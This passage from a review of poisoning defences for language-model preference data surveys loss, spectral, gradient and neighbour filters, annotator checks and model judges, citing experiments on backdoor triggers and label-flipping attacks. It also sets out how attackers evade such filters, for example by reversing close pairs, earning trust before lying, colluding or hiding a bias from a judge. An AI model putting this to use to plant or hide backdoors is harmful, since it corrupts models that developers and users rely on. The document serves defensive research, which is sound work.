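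Clean training between two poisoned stages can stop the attack from working. When Llama 3 8B went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then PPO, clean DPO weakened the fine-tuning backdoor so much that a poisoned reward model could not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model. A developer who uses this sequence and can check only one dataset closely might do best to check the DPO data. But Anwar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors, especially from larger models, so developers cannot rely on a clean later stage to remove them.

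### Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a filter by poisoning a dataset with a published attack and counting how much of the poison the filter finds. But a real attacker may learn how the filter works and change the poison to evade it. For example, a filter that looks for rare strings would do well against the odd trigger words of early attacks but could miss an ordinary sentence like the one Sanderson and colleagues used. An attacker with a copy of the filter could also test many candidate pairs and submit only those that pass.

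For image classifiers, researchers can design attacks against a specific defence and let an algorithm search for the strongest one. Rando and colleagues argue that this is much harder for language models, because nobody can set clear limits on the possible attacks or search them efficiently. People still find better jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than algorithms do. Rando and colleagues also report that the original tests of several defences overestimated their strength, and that developers train models to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions inserted into the text a model reads) mainly on known attacks. Their examples don't concern poisoning filters, but a filter designed around known poison has the same weakness. They compare six research areas on seven difficulties in defining, solving and evaluating problems, and only poisoning has all seven.

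The cost of training runs matters less when studying preference data on small open models, because researchers can afford to train them on both clean and poisoned data and compare the results. Cost remains a serious obstacle to finding out whether a filter that protects a small model would also protect the largest ones.

The way researchers measure success can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence can get a near-perfect score if it resembles the model that judges the results, because both fail in the same cases. Several poisoning studies measure harm with a clean reward model. If a filter used that model to find suspect pairs, it would miss any poison the model misjudged, and the final test could miss the resulting behaviour too. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a reward model may not capture everything people care about, and recommend large-scale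 human evaluation. A fair test also needs to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would appear perfectly safe.

For scientific progress, Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. One such problem is defending against an attacker who can flip at most a fixed number of labels. A defence proven to work for every possible choice of flips within that limit would not depend on a list of known attacks, though the proof would not cover injected pairs.

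Developers can also test their own training. Anwar and colleagues suggest adding harmless dummy poison to pretraining data and watching whether the model picks up the planted behaviour. A developer could try the same with preference data by adding a few hundred pairs that teach the model a harmless quirk after a trigger, then filtering and training as usual. If the quirk appears, the filter failed to stop even a simple attack. If it doesn't, the developer has evidence only about poison that resembles the planted pairs.

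## Do statistical filters find poisoned pairs?

A statistical filter scores each pair with a calculation on the data, or on a model trained on the data, without asking a person or another model which response is better. Most of these filters come from image classification, and they mostly failed in tests on preference data for language models. One filter caught about 60% of the poison from one attack, and another weakened an attack but left the chatbot more harmful than before.

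### Removing the pairs with the highest loss

If most labels are honest, a model trained on all the data should learn their general pattern, and the false labels should have a high loss. A developer can therefore remove the pairs with the highest loss and train a new model on the rest. This works only if the false labels contradict what the first model learned from the other data.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the DPO study described earlier, tested loss-based filtering on a Mistral model with 5% of its training pairs poisoned. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs, whether the attacker had picked them at random, by margin or by gradient direction.

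Wang and colleagues filtered the data and also retrained the chatbot on what remained. Their RankPoison attack had reversed 5% of labels to make answers longer, and their filter dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest loss.

| | Clean data | Poisoned data | Poisoned data after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
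| Reward model's accuracy on safety pairs | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |

The filter undid about 40% of the added length, but the rate of harmful answers rose by two percentage points. A developer who checked only the reward model would have missed this increase, because the reward model's accuracy on safety pairs returned to the clean level. The rate may have risen because the filter removed many honestly labelled pairs on difficult safety cases, so the chatbot learned less about them. Running the same filter on clean data would test this explanation. The increase is small enough that it could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

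RankPoison is hard to catch this way because of how it chooses its pairs. Suppose a clean reward model scores the winner d points above the loser. Reversing the label raises that model's loss on the pair by

−log σ(−d) + log σ(d) = d

so the increase is exactly the gap in reward. In the ibuprofen example the gap was 0.5, and the loss rose from 0.47 to 0.97. RankPoison keeps only candidates with small gaps, so its false labels barely raise the loss. This restriction also weakens the attack. Without it, the average answer grew to 116 tokens, though harmful answers also rose to 16.7%. A loss filter may therefore still be useful for forcing attackers to choose less effective pairs.

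Honest disagreement between annotators also makes poisoned pairs hard to find. Wu and colleagues set their loss filter using the number of labels the attacker could reverse, which no real defender would know, and removed one and a half times that many pairs. In their language experiment, with about 90 reversed labels among 30,000, the filter removed about 135 pairs and had no significant effect on the attack.

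Suppose the reward model disagreed with a quarter of the honest labels, as in the earlier example. About 7,500 honest pairs would then have a loss above 0.69, the value for a tie. A falsely labelled pair would need a higher loss than about 98% of these to be among the 135 pairs removed.

Long training can also remove the high loss that helps a filter spot poisoned pairs. Before any poisoning, the neural network that Wu and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews ranked 100% of its training pairs as labelled, compared with 92.3% of new pairs. A network that can fit every label it trains on may also fit the false ones, and the loss on poisoned pairs would then fall along with the rest.

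### Removing the pairs with the lowest loss

A backdoor can give poisoned pairs a lower loss than honest ones, the reverse of what is usually assumed. Every pair that contains the trigger favours the more harmful response, so the trigger predicts the label more reliably than anything in an ordinary pair does. Once the model has learned this rule, it ranks the poisoned pairs the way they are labelled. The loss is 0.05 on a poisoned pair where the model favours the labelled winner by a margin of 3, and 1.31 on an honest pair that it ranks wrongly by a margin of 1. Removing high-loss pairs would therefore discard the honest pair and keep the poisoned one.

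Pathmanathan and colleagues therefore also tried removing the pairs with the lowest loss. This caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had chosen pairs by their margin, but missed most of it when the pairs were chosen at random or by gradient. This is probably because pairs with large margins contain two clearly different responses, which a model can easily learn to rank in either order. Randomly chosen pairs include many whose responses are hard to tell apart, and the loss on these stays moderate even after the model has learned the trigger.

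A filter that catches 60% of the poisoned pairs still leaves many in the data. About 2,130 pairs in their dataset were poisoned. If the filter removed a tenth of the data, it would take out about 1,280 poisoned pairs and 2,980 honest ones. The remaining 850 poisoned pairs would make up 2.2% of the filtered dataset, and in the same team's attack experiments, 1% was enough for the attack to succeed when the attacker chose pairs by margin. The model learned the remaining pairs less thoroughly, so they might do less damage than that comparison suggests.

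An attacker who expected this filter could instead choose pairs by gradient direction, which is less effective than choosing by margin but more effective than choosing at random.

The defender also has to know which end of the range to cut. Removing both ends would discard about twice as many pairs, most of them honest, and would still miss poison with ordinary scores. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on image generators, found this problem with two reward-based filters. One flagged pairs whose winner had a low reward, and the other flagged pairs whose winner had a small lead over the loser. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, they caught 8.6% and 4.5% of the poison respectively, compared with the 5% that random flagging would have caught. Also checking for unusually high rewards did not help, because few poisoned pairs had them.

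### Outliers in a model's representations

Other filters ignore the loss and examine how a trained network represents each example internally, as a long list of numbers. The spectral method, which dates from 2018, has three steps:

1. Record each example's representation h in the network's last layer, and calculate the average μ over all examples.
2. Find the direction v in which the representations vary most.
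3. Score each example by (v · (h − μ))², its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove the highest scores.

The method suits a certain kind of attack on image classifiers. Suppose someone puts a yellow sticker on pictures of many different objects and labels them all "stop sign". The network then recognises the real stop signs by the red octagon and the stickered images by the sticker. This is the main difference within the class, so the scores separate the two groups.

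A simplified calculation shows how much this depends on the share of poison. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned, their representations sit a distance D from the honest average, and honest examples vary little in that direction. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. The direction becomes the main one only if this exceeds s², the largest variance among honest examples in any direction, so D must be greater than s / √(ε(1 − ε)). At 5% poison, D must be at least 4.6 times s, and at 0.3%, at least 18 times s.

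Poison is much easier to find when the data is divided into classes. If an attacker puts poison amounting to 5% of the dataset into one of ten equal classes, it makes up about a third of that class, and a distance of 2.1 times s is enough to detect it. Honest images in one class also vary less than those in the whole dataset, so s is smaller.

Preference data has no such classes. The label records only which of two responses won, and a developer can store every pair with its winner first, which puts all pairs in one group. The main variation in that group is more likely to come from the topic, length or style of the text than from label tampering.

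Pathmanathan and colleagues found no clear separation between poisoned and clean pairs, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned and the backdoor was well established. They note that image classifiers amplify the backdoor signal in their last layers, because the trigger strongly predicts the wrong class. They did not see this amplification in language models.

Wu and colleagues had to adapt the method for text. They represented each response with a text embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, put the winner's list before the loser's and searched the combined lists for outliers. Reversing a label only swaps the two halves, so a false label would stand out only if winning responses usually looked different from losing ones, and often they don't. The filter had no significant effect on their language data.

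### Clusters of gradients

Poisoned pairs serve a common purpose, so they might push the model in similar directions during training. Gradient clustering tests for this. The developer calculates each pair's gradient early in training, usually for the last layer only, and groups pairs with similar gradients. In image classification, effective poison tends to fall into small, sparse clusters, which the developer drops.

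Pathmanathan and colleagues clustered the gradients of a Llama 2 model trained on data with 5% poison. They used five and then ten clusters, after two, three and four passes through the data. The poisoned pairs were mostly spread across the large clusters, mixed with clean pairs. A few clusters consisted mainly of poison, but each contained only one to five pairs, so removing them would have made almost no difference.

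This may be because the DPO gradient depends on the text of both responses, and a poisoned pair about burglary has little text in common with one about drugs. Reversing a pair's label reverses the direction of its gradient but does not bring it closer to the gradients of other reversed pairs. Two poisoned pairs can both teach the model to obey the trigger even though most of each gradient concerns unrelated words.

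This is consistent with the finding that attacks work best when the poisoned gradients agree. Many gradients can share a weak component that adds up over hundreds of pairs, even though no two are similar enough to form a cluster.

### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour relabelling corrects labels instead of removing examples. For each training example, the method finds the most similar others, and if a large enough majority of them have a different label, it changes the example's label to match. Pathmanathan et al. and Wu et al. both mention the method as a defence against label flips, but neither team tested it.

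Applying a filter that relies on majority labels to preference pairs would take some care. The labels "first response better" and "second response better" depend on the order in which the responses were stored, so a majority of either is uninformative. A developer could instead compare how the winner differs from the loser in each pair. If the winners in a group of similar pairs all add a safety warning, another similar pair whose winner omits one would look suspicious.

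Similar questions can have different best answers, since one user may want a short reply and another a long one. A few hundred poisoned pairs that share a trigger may also be each other's nearest neighbours, and their labels agree. Wu and colleagues' attack concentrates on similar responses, so it can corrupt a whole neighbourhood. Relabelling there could turn the remaining correct labels into false ones.

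The closest published test was of a related family of filters, which remove examples that lie unusually far from their neighbours. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. In one kind of poisoned pair, the image shows a green traffic light, the question is what colour it is, and "green" is correctly marked as a better answer than "red". The attacker changes only the image, shifting the brightness of each colour by at most 8 steps on a 256-step scale. The changes are hard to see, but an algorithm chooses them so that training on the pair pushes the model towards calling red lights green.

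Adding 2% of these pairs to about 12,300 clean ones made a 2-billion-parameter model call red traffic lights green in 98% of test images. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Reversing labels instead gave a success rate of 98.5%, so false labels made the attack barely more effective. A similar attack on car colours worked in 66.5% of cases with 5% poisoned pairs.

Jian and Yang then tried three distance-based filters, using two image encoders to measure similarity. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each filter found when it removed 10% of the data, averaged over the traffic-light and car attacks.

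| Filter | What it measures | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| k-distance | Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DAO | Isolation, adjusted for the local complexity of the data | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| SLOF | Distance compared with that of the neighbours | 8.5% | 12.9% |

Two of the three filters did far worse than chance, which means the poisoned images had closer neighbours than ordinary images did. This is probably because each attack used a couple of hundred pictures of the same subject. Images of green traffic lights resemble one another, while the clean dataset covers many kinds of scenes, so a filter that removes isolated examples leaves such a group in place.

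The attack has limits. Jian and Yang assumed that the attacker has the model's exact starting weights, and images made for one model worked much less well on others, with success rates from 12.5% to 59%. Saving the poisoned images as compressed JPEG files before training also largely stopped the car attack, but not the other two attacks in the study. Text can't be changed invisibly in the way an image can, because any edit alters characters that a reader could notice. Still, the study shows that a dataset with only correct labels can be unsafe for models that learn from images.

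### Poisoned replies that resemble clean ones

Injected pairs contain text that the attacker wrote, so a filter could search for unusual wording. Baumgärtner and colleagues checked for this in their own attack by comparing each planted reply with the reply that people had originally preferred, in both meaning and shared word sequences. Similarity was high on both measures, as the researchers had intended. They had also discarded any planted reply more than one and a half times as long as the original. They conclude that anomaly detection and clustering would not easily find these pairs, but they did not run such a filter.

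Other figures in the same paper are more encouraging for a defender. They show how far overall word frequencies differed between groups of replies, on a scale where 0 means identical. On the Anthropic data, the difference was 0.15 between preferred and rejected replies and 0.27 between preferred and planted replies. On the Stanford data, the figures were 0.11 and 0.32. The planted replies therefore look normal individually but differ as a group, partly because they all mention the same company or cause. A defender doesn't know in advance which pairs form the group, but could check whether any name appears more often than expected among preferred replies. Honest data also has popular topics, so this check would produce names to investigate, not a list of poisoned pairs.

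The attackers also left repeated prompts, because they added each new pair without removing the one they had copied. Repeats would look normal in the Stanford data, which has about nine pairs per prompt. In the Anthropic data every prompt was originally unique, so a simple search for repeated prompts should find the injected pairs. Attackers could defeat this check by writing new prompts, but it takes almost no compute to run.

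### A defence that helped in some domains

Wu and colleagues tested their defences on four kinds of data, and the results varied widely. Besides the loss and spectral filters, they tried ALIBI, a method from privacy research that adds random noise to every label, then estimates the true label from the noisy one and the model's predictions. ALIBI limits how much the model can learn from any single label, but it doesn't identify poisoned pairs.

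| Data | Loss filter | Spectral filter | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped considerably in two of three tasks |
| Atari games | Limited effect, similar to ALIBI | Generally ineffective | Limited effect |
| Amazon reviews | Not particularly effective | Not particularly effective | Cut attack success from 100% to about 60% or 40% |
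| Language model safety data | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

With 10% poison, the success rate on Amazon reviews fell to about 60% for attacks that promote a review and about 40% for attacks that push one down. Attacks on the robot tasks remained fairly successful at the same poison level, whatever the defence.

The language attack used far less poison (0.3%) and still succeeded almost completely against every defence. The repetition in that dataset may explain why ALIBI failed too, since random noise on individual labels averages out over many nearly identical responses. This result comes from a single run, so it is less certain than the others.

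Wu and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift, which tries to find a clean subset of the data instead of the poison. They left it out of the language experiment because it requires training and evaluating the model repeatedly, which was impractical at that size.

### Newer detectors

Some recent work reports better results using a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal representation into a large set of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A trigger that is hard to detect in the original representation may activate a feature that ordinary text almost never activates.

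*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested detection on a deliberately poisoned reward model. The researchers altered test inputs by paraphrasing them, inserting a pattern or adding a backdoor trigger, and mixed all three kinds together. Many features that were rarely active on normal inputs became strongly active on the altered ones. With these sparse features, detection scores on Anthropic's data were at least 93.6 out of 100, compared with 73.0 or less without them. Detection scores with the features were at least 99.4 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

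These scores are for spotting altered inputs to an already poisoned model, which is easier than cleaning its training data. The reward model ranked all the normal versions of the test pairs correctly and all the altered versions wrongly, so the test covered only alterations that had worked. A developer could run such a detector over the training pairs after a first round of training, and it might do well against triggers. It would have much less evidence for detecting a plain label flip, where all the text is genuine.

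*SAFER* (2025) uses sparse features to find annotations in the preference dataset that are faulty or have an especially large effect on a reward model's safety judgements. The paper contrasts this with other recent methods for cleaning preference data, such as COBRA and fDPO, which it describes as relying on rules of thumb or on several models together. Those methods address data quality in general, and ordinary labelling mistakes are easier to outvote than errors an attacker has chosen to reinforce one another.

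*SAFER* also uses small amounts of controlled poisoning to show how vulnerable reward models are. A tool that finds the most influential pairs is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. It narrows the defender's search from a whole dataset to a short list, but someone still has to read those pairs and decide which labels are wrong.

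## Can a second opinion expose a poisoned label?

A developer can check a label by asking a second person or another model which response is better, and investigate if the answer differs from the label. Statistical filters don't make this comparison. Researchers have long used such checks to catch careless or confused annotators. Saboteurs are harder to catch because they can prepare for a check they know about.

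### Asking people again

One simple check is to show each annotator some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

Repeating comparisons exposes people who click at random. Suppose honest annotators match their earlier choice 68% of the time, as in the small study of chatbots with memory, and random clickers match theirs 50% of the time. A developer who dismisses everyone with fewer than 12 matches in 20 repeats would remove about 75% of the random clickers and 16% of the honest annotators. A saboteur who prefers the harmful response whenever a certain word appears would probably stay, because following a fixed rule may make them look more consistent than honest annotators.

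Another option is to give each pair to three annotators and accept the majority's choice. If 5% of annotators are colluding, the false label wins on a pair where all honest annotators agree only if at least two of the three are colluders, which happens 0.7% of the time. Voting removes most of the poisoned labels from clear-cut pairs, but it triples the labelling cost.

A second opinion works much less well on close pairs, where honest people often disagree. If 40% of honest people prefer response B, a panel of three honest annotators chooses B by majority vote 35% of the time. Replacing one of them with a saboteur who always votes for B raises this to 64%.

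### Questions with agreed answers

Developers can also mix in test questions, pairs where one response is so plainly wrong or off-topic that any attentive reader would reject it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends similar calibration tasks, along with regular audits, for annotators whose standards drift.

Test questions catch people who don't read the responses and saboteurs who lie about everything. Even someone who reverses a random 5% of labels has only a 36% chance of answering all 20 test questions correctly. But a saboteur can pass by choosing when to lie. In the backdoor attack that Rando and Tramèr studied, the annotator lies only when the prompt contains the trigger. The developer can't put the trigger in a test question without knowing it, so the attacker can answer every test honestly. An attacker who reverses only close pairs also passes, because test questions need an agreed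 answer and close pairs don't have one. Annotators who compare notes may also recognise test questions that the developer reuses.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that an honest person's other labels are reliable either. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent judgements even among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

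When several people have labelled each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any correct answers. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979. A simplified version for preference pairs has four steps:

1. Take the majority label for each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
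3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If an annotator is right with probability p, their vote gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for 70% and zero for 50%. Below 50% the weight is negative, which counts the vote towards the other label, so an annotator who always lies still helps the developer find the right answer.

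An attacker can exploit this weighting by labelling honestly for months. Once their estimated accuracy reaches 90%, one false label from them outweighs the labels of two honest colleagues who are each right 70% of the time. If all votes counted equally, the colleagues would win.

Collusion is a problem because the method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If colluders form the majority on a group of pairs, the method treats their answers as correct and lowers the weight of the honest annotators who disagreed. It also lowers the weight of honest annotators who share a minority opinion, even though they have made no mistakes.

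### Separating the writer from the ranker

The backdoor attack by Rando and Tramèr would be much harder if one person wrote each prompt and another ranked the responses. In the Anthropic data, the same person does both.

Suppose 5% of annotators collude, and the developer has a random second annotator rank the responses to each prompt. The colluders can put the trigger in 5% of the prompts, but they rank only 5% of those, or 0.25% of the whole dataset. Honest annotators rank the other triggered prompts, and their labels teach the reward model that the trigger makes no difference. To put false labels on most of the triggered pairs, the colluders would need to make up about half of the rankers.

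This protection depends on random assignment, which a dishonest labelling platform could bypass by sending triggered prompts to its own accounts. The split also doesn't stop a ranker who reverses labels on a subject that other people raise anyway, such as a particular medicine. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes an annotator who can change only the label as arguably the most realistic attacker.

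### The cost to honest annotators

Checks on annotators can remove honest people whose judgements are unusual. The best measurement of this is still from Ghafouri and colleagues, who filtered their annotators and found that 18.6% of majority verdicts changed, although the details make that figure harder to interpret.

The verdicts came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than comparing responses. For each of the 100 annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation among random sets of that person's ratings. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

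The filter kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, which is far more drastic than removing a few unreliable people. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and compared the majority verdicts with and without the filter. An appendix lists 17 reversed verdicts but no total, so the percentage is hard to check. The 13-point shift they report in average ratings is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

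The filter shifted the verdicts toward "harmful", because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators might correct for careless leniency, but it might also remove people who distinguish sharply between mild and severe requests on the same theme, since their ratings vary too.

Race, sex, age, education, income and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. The annotators also did not fall into separate good and bad clusters, so any cut-off would remove some people who were almost identical to others it kept. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

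Some of the disagreement appears to be informative. *PluriHarms* reports that methods tailored to individual annotators predicted their judgements better than consensus-based methods did, which would be unlikely if dissent were just random error. All its annotators were in the United States and worked in English, so honest opinion worldwide probably varies more.

### Screening by another model

A model can check a whole dataset far more cheaply than people can. The developer uses a language model or a trusted reward model to score both responses in each pair, and flags the pair if the response labelled as worse scores higher.

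Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. The datasets contained ordinary errors and disagreements but no deliberate poison. One method used GPT-4o as the judge, and another took a majority vote among six public reward models. For each method, the researchers tried both removing the flagged pairs and reversing their labels. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. These are the average scores:

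| Cleaning method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, pairs removed | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, labels reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Six reward models, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six reward models, labels reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts kept, labels ignored | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

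Removing pairs worked better than reversing labels on all four datasets, with either kind of judge. The difference was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where reversing the labels rejected by the six reward models halved the score. Yeh and Li explain that a wrong label is only one of several possible faults. If both responses contain harmful advice, for example, reversing the label still leaves a harmful response as the winner. They read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had vague or empty prompts and some had correct labels.

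The committee of reward models also beat the single judge, GPT-4o, on every dataset. The two usually disagreed about pairs whose responses were similar in quality. When both responses were harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, and it kept the pair about half the time. The committee tended to split its votes on such pairs and was more likely to remove them.

These scores don't show that either method was good at finding wrong labels. The method in the last row selected prompts by their complexity, without using the labels, yet it beat the GPT-4o judge on three of the four datasets. Cleaning can improve a model simply by giving it better prompts. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without ground truth they couldn't measure how many bad labels a filter found or how many good ones it removed.

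A trusted model is worse at detecting poisoned pairs that an attacker has chosen or written carefully. Fu and colleagues scored their own injected pairs with a reward model. Replies altered to mention Tesla averaged 59.5, against 55.3 for the replies that people had rejected. The altered replies outscored the rejected ones for all four planted terms, and for Starbucks and immigration they even outscored the originals. A filter using that reward model would therefore tend to accept the attacker's labels.

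Whether a judge catches a flipped label can depend on what it is asked to compare. In the pairs that Fu and colleagues chose for their attack on helpfulness, the labelled winner and loser had almost the same overall rating, 14.15 and 14.35, but their helpfulness ratings were 2.43 and 4.34. A judge comparing overall quality would find a near tie, while one comparing only helpfulness would find a clear error. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's aim could check each quality separately, but that would also flag many honest pairs, because the better response overall is often worse in some respect.

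### Keeping only the highest-scored pairs

In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues also tested a much more aggressive filter, which gave every pair a score related to instruction-following and kept only the top 10%. They used it against the attack that reversed 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback. The table shows how many points the trigger took off each quality score, so lower numbers mean a weaker attack.

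| Quality under attack | Llama 3 8B, unfiltered | Llama 3 8B, filtered | Qwen-1.5 14B, unfiltered | Qwen-1.5 14B, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 48.0 | 8.4 | 50.2 | 6.4 |
| Truthfulness | 14.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Honesty | 6.9 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| Instruction-following | 46.9 | 6.1 | 45.7 | 7.6 |

The filter reduced the damage to helpfulness by more than 80% in both models. When the trigger was absent, the filtered models scored almost the same as the clean model on the quality under attack. But the filter discarded about 55,800 of roughly 62,000 pairs, many of them unpoisoned.

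The experiment doesn't show that the filter distinguished poisoned pairs from clean ones. Fu and colleagues don't report how many of the 3,098 poisoned pairs were in the top 10%. A random tenth of the dataset would have contained about 310 of them, and the poisoning rate would still have been 5%. But with only one pass of training, the model would have encountered the trigger far less often and might not have learned the backdoor. Training another model on a random tenth would show how much of the improvement came from having less data.

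The score may not have involved a second opinion about the label. Yeh and Li tested a similarly named score that measures how much the prompt helps a model predict the response. Their score can show that a reply has little to do with the question, but not which of two relevant replies is better. In their tests, filtering preferred responses by this score produced a worse model than no cleaning did on all four datasets.

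Fu and colleagues also screened the finished models' answers with Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe content. This made little difference, reducing the loss of helpfulness in Llama 3 8B from 48.0 points to 47.5. Unhelpful answers usually aren't unsafe, so Llama Guard usually doesn't flag them.

A check can still be useful if it finds the trigger but misses many of the poisoned pairs. In another test, Fu and colleagues trained the poisoned models further on triggered prompts with normal answers. For Llama 3 8B, the number of answers mentioning Trump fell from 7,397 to 18 out of 8,552, compared with 36 for a clean model. This repair required knowing the trigger, so it can't replace the search for suspicious data.

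### Poison that a judge can't see

Sometimes no single example looks suspicious, even to a judge told what to look for. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Phantom Transfer* using instruction-tuning data, where each prompt has one response and no preference label. Language models with a hidden bias towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers discarded answers that revealed the bias, but models trained on the rest still acquired it.

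The researchers then tested data-level defences, including a judge that had a full description of the attack and its target, which flagged 1.4% to 5.8% of the examples, depending on the target. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in 56% of answers to questions about its favourites, compared with 50% when the researchers had removed a random tenth of the data. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened some attacks but did not reliably stop them.

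The detection rate was low partly because the researchers had already used the same judge model to discard suspicious answers when building the dataset, which left few obvious ones for the defence to find. The test is therefore a good simulation of an attacker with access to the defender's filter, but a poor guide to how well judges detect poison in general. The training data in the main tests was also entirely poisoned, so all of it was still poisoned after a filter removed 6%. In further tests, the attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned.

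These results may not carry over to preference data. An attacker who injects responses into a preference dataset could try to hide a bias in the same way, but Draganov and colleagues did not test this or show that a poisoning rate of a few per cent would be enough.

### The circularity objection

Using a model to check human labels can seem circular, since a fully reliable checker could do the labelling itself. An unreliable checker will delete honest labels that differ from its own and keep wrong labels that match its mistakes.

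Some developers use models to label preference data, and several public preference datasets contain model judgements. This removes the risk from dishonest annotators, but any bias in the judge affects every pair. Ghafouri and colleagues note that language-model judges can favour longer responses or responses in a particular position. They point out that researchers usually validate such judges by comparing them with human labels. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of reliability if the human labels were poor. A reward model trained on a poisoned public dataset would be an even worse check, because it might have learned the backdoor it is supposed to find.

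However, the objection applies only if the judge has to settle every pair. A model may recognise a grossly wrong label even if it can't tell which of two good answers is better. Draganov and colleagues found some support for this when they tested their judge on cruder attacks. Without a description of the attack, the judge caught every example that contained a conspicuous trigger word in one dataset. It also flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger, but these had other problems.

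The benefit of limiting the judge to clear cases shows up in the earlier invented dataset of 10,000 pairs, 500 of them with reversed labels. Suppose one response is clearly better in 30% of the pairs, and on those the judge disagrees with only 5% of the honest labels. It then disagrees with 95% of the reversed ones. If the developer acts only on these pairs, the results compare with the original filter as follows:

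| | Judge acts on every pair | Judge acts on clear cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pairs removed | 2,375 | About 143 |
| Poisoned pairs removed | 375 | About 143 |
| Removed pairs that are poisoned | 13.6% | 50% |
| Poisoning rate afterwards | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The cautious filter keeps 98.5% of the honest data and leaves close disagreements alone, but it misses most of the poison. It does much better if the attacker has reversed clear-cut pairs, which were the most influential ones in the DPO experiments. If all 500 reversed labels are on clear-cut pairs, the filter removes 475 of them, and the poisoning rate falls to about 0.3%.

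An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid clear cases. For a jailbreak backdoor under DPO, the attacker would probably have to give up the most effective pairs and poison more of the data. An attacker with another aim may lose little by avoiding clear cases. RankPoison made answers longer by reversing close pairs, and Wenbin Wu found in an experiment that errors on close pairs did the most damage to general accuracy.

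The cautious filter can also harm honest minorities if the judge is confident about a question on which people reasonably disagree, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request. Developers can reduce this risk by having people read the flagged pairs before removing any, as Ghafouri and colleagues advise for their own checks. At three minutes per pair, reading the 285 flagged pairs would take about 14 hours, while reading the whole dataset would take 500.

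A developer can estimate how many poisoned labels such a filter misses by reversing some trusted labels and counting how many it flags. Measuring false alarms requires honest labels that people have checked carefully. Yeh and Li suggest building a shared benchmark with at least some verified labels.

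## What protects a model when the filter misses the poison?

Even a good filter leaves some poisoned pairs in the data, so developers also need ways to limit the damage those pairs do. They can take the data for different training stages from different sources, change the training loss, replace preference labels with a program that checks answers, or test the finished model. These defences don't require finding each poisoned pair, but most require the developer to trust something else.

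### Separate data sources

In their main experiments, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data. To estimate what an attacker could achieve by poisoning only the fine-tuning data, they had a clean reward model choose among answers from their poisoned language models. After fine-tuning and after the first round of best-of-N, it rarely chose an answer with the planted opinion, although some candidates contained it. It chose such answers frequently only when most of the candidates contained the opinion.

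A reward model that neither rewards nor penalises the opinion should leave it about as common as before. If 5% of answers contain it, about 5% of the chosen answers will too, and the next round starts from roughly the same rate. The opinion spreads only if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain it.

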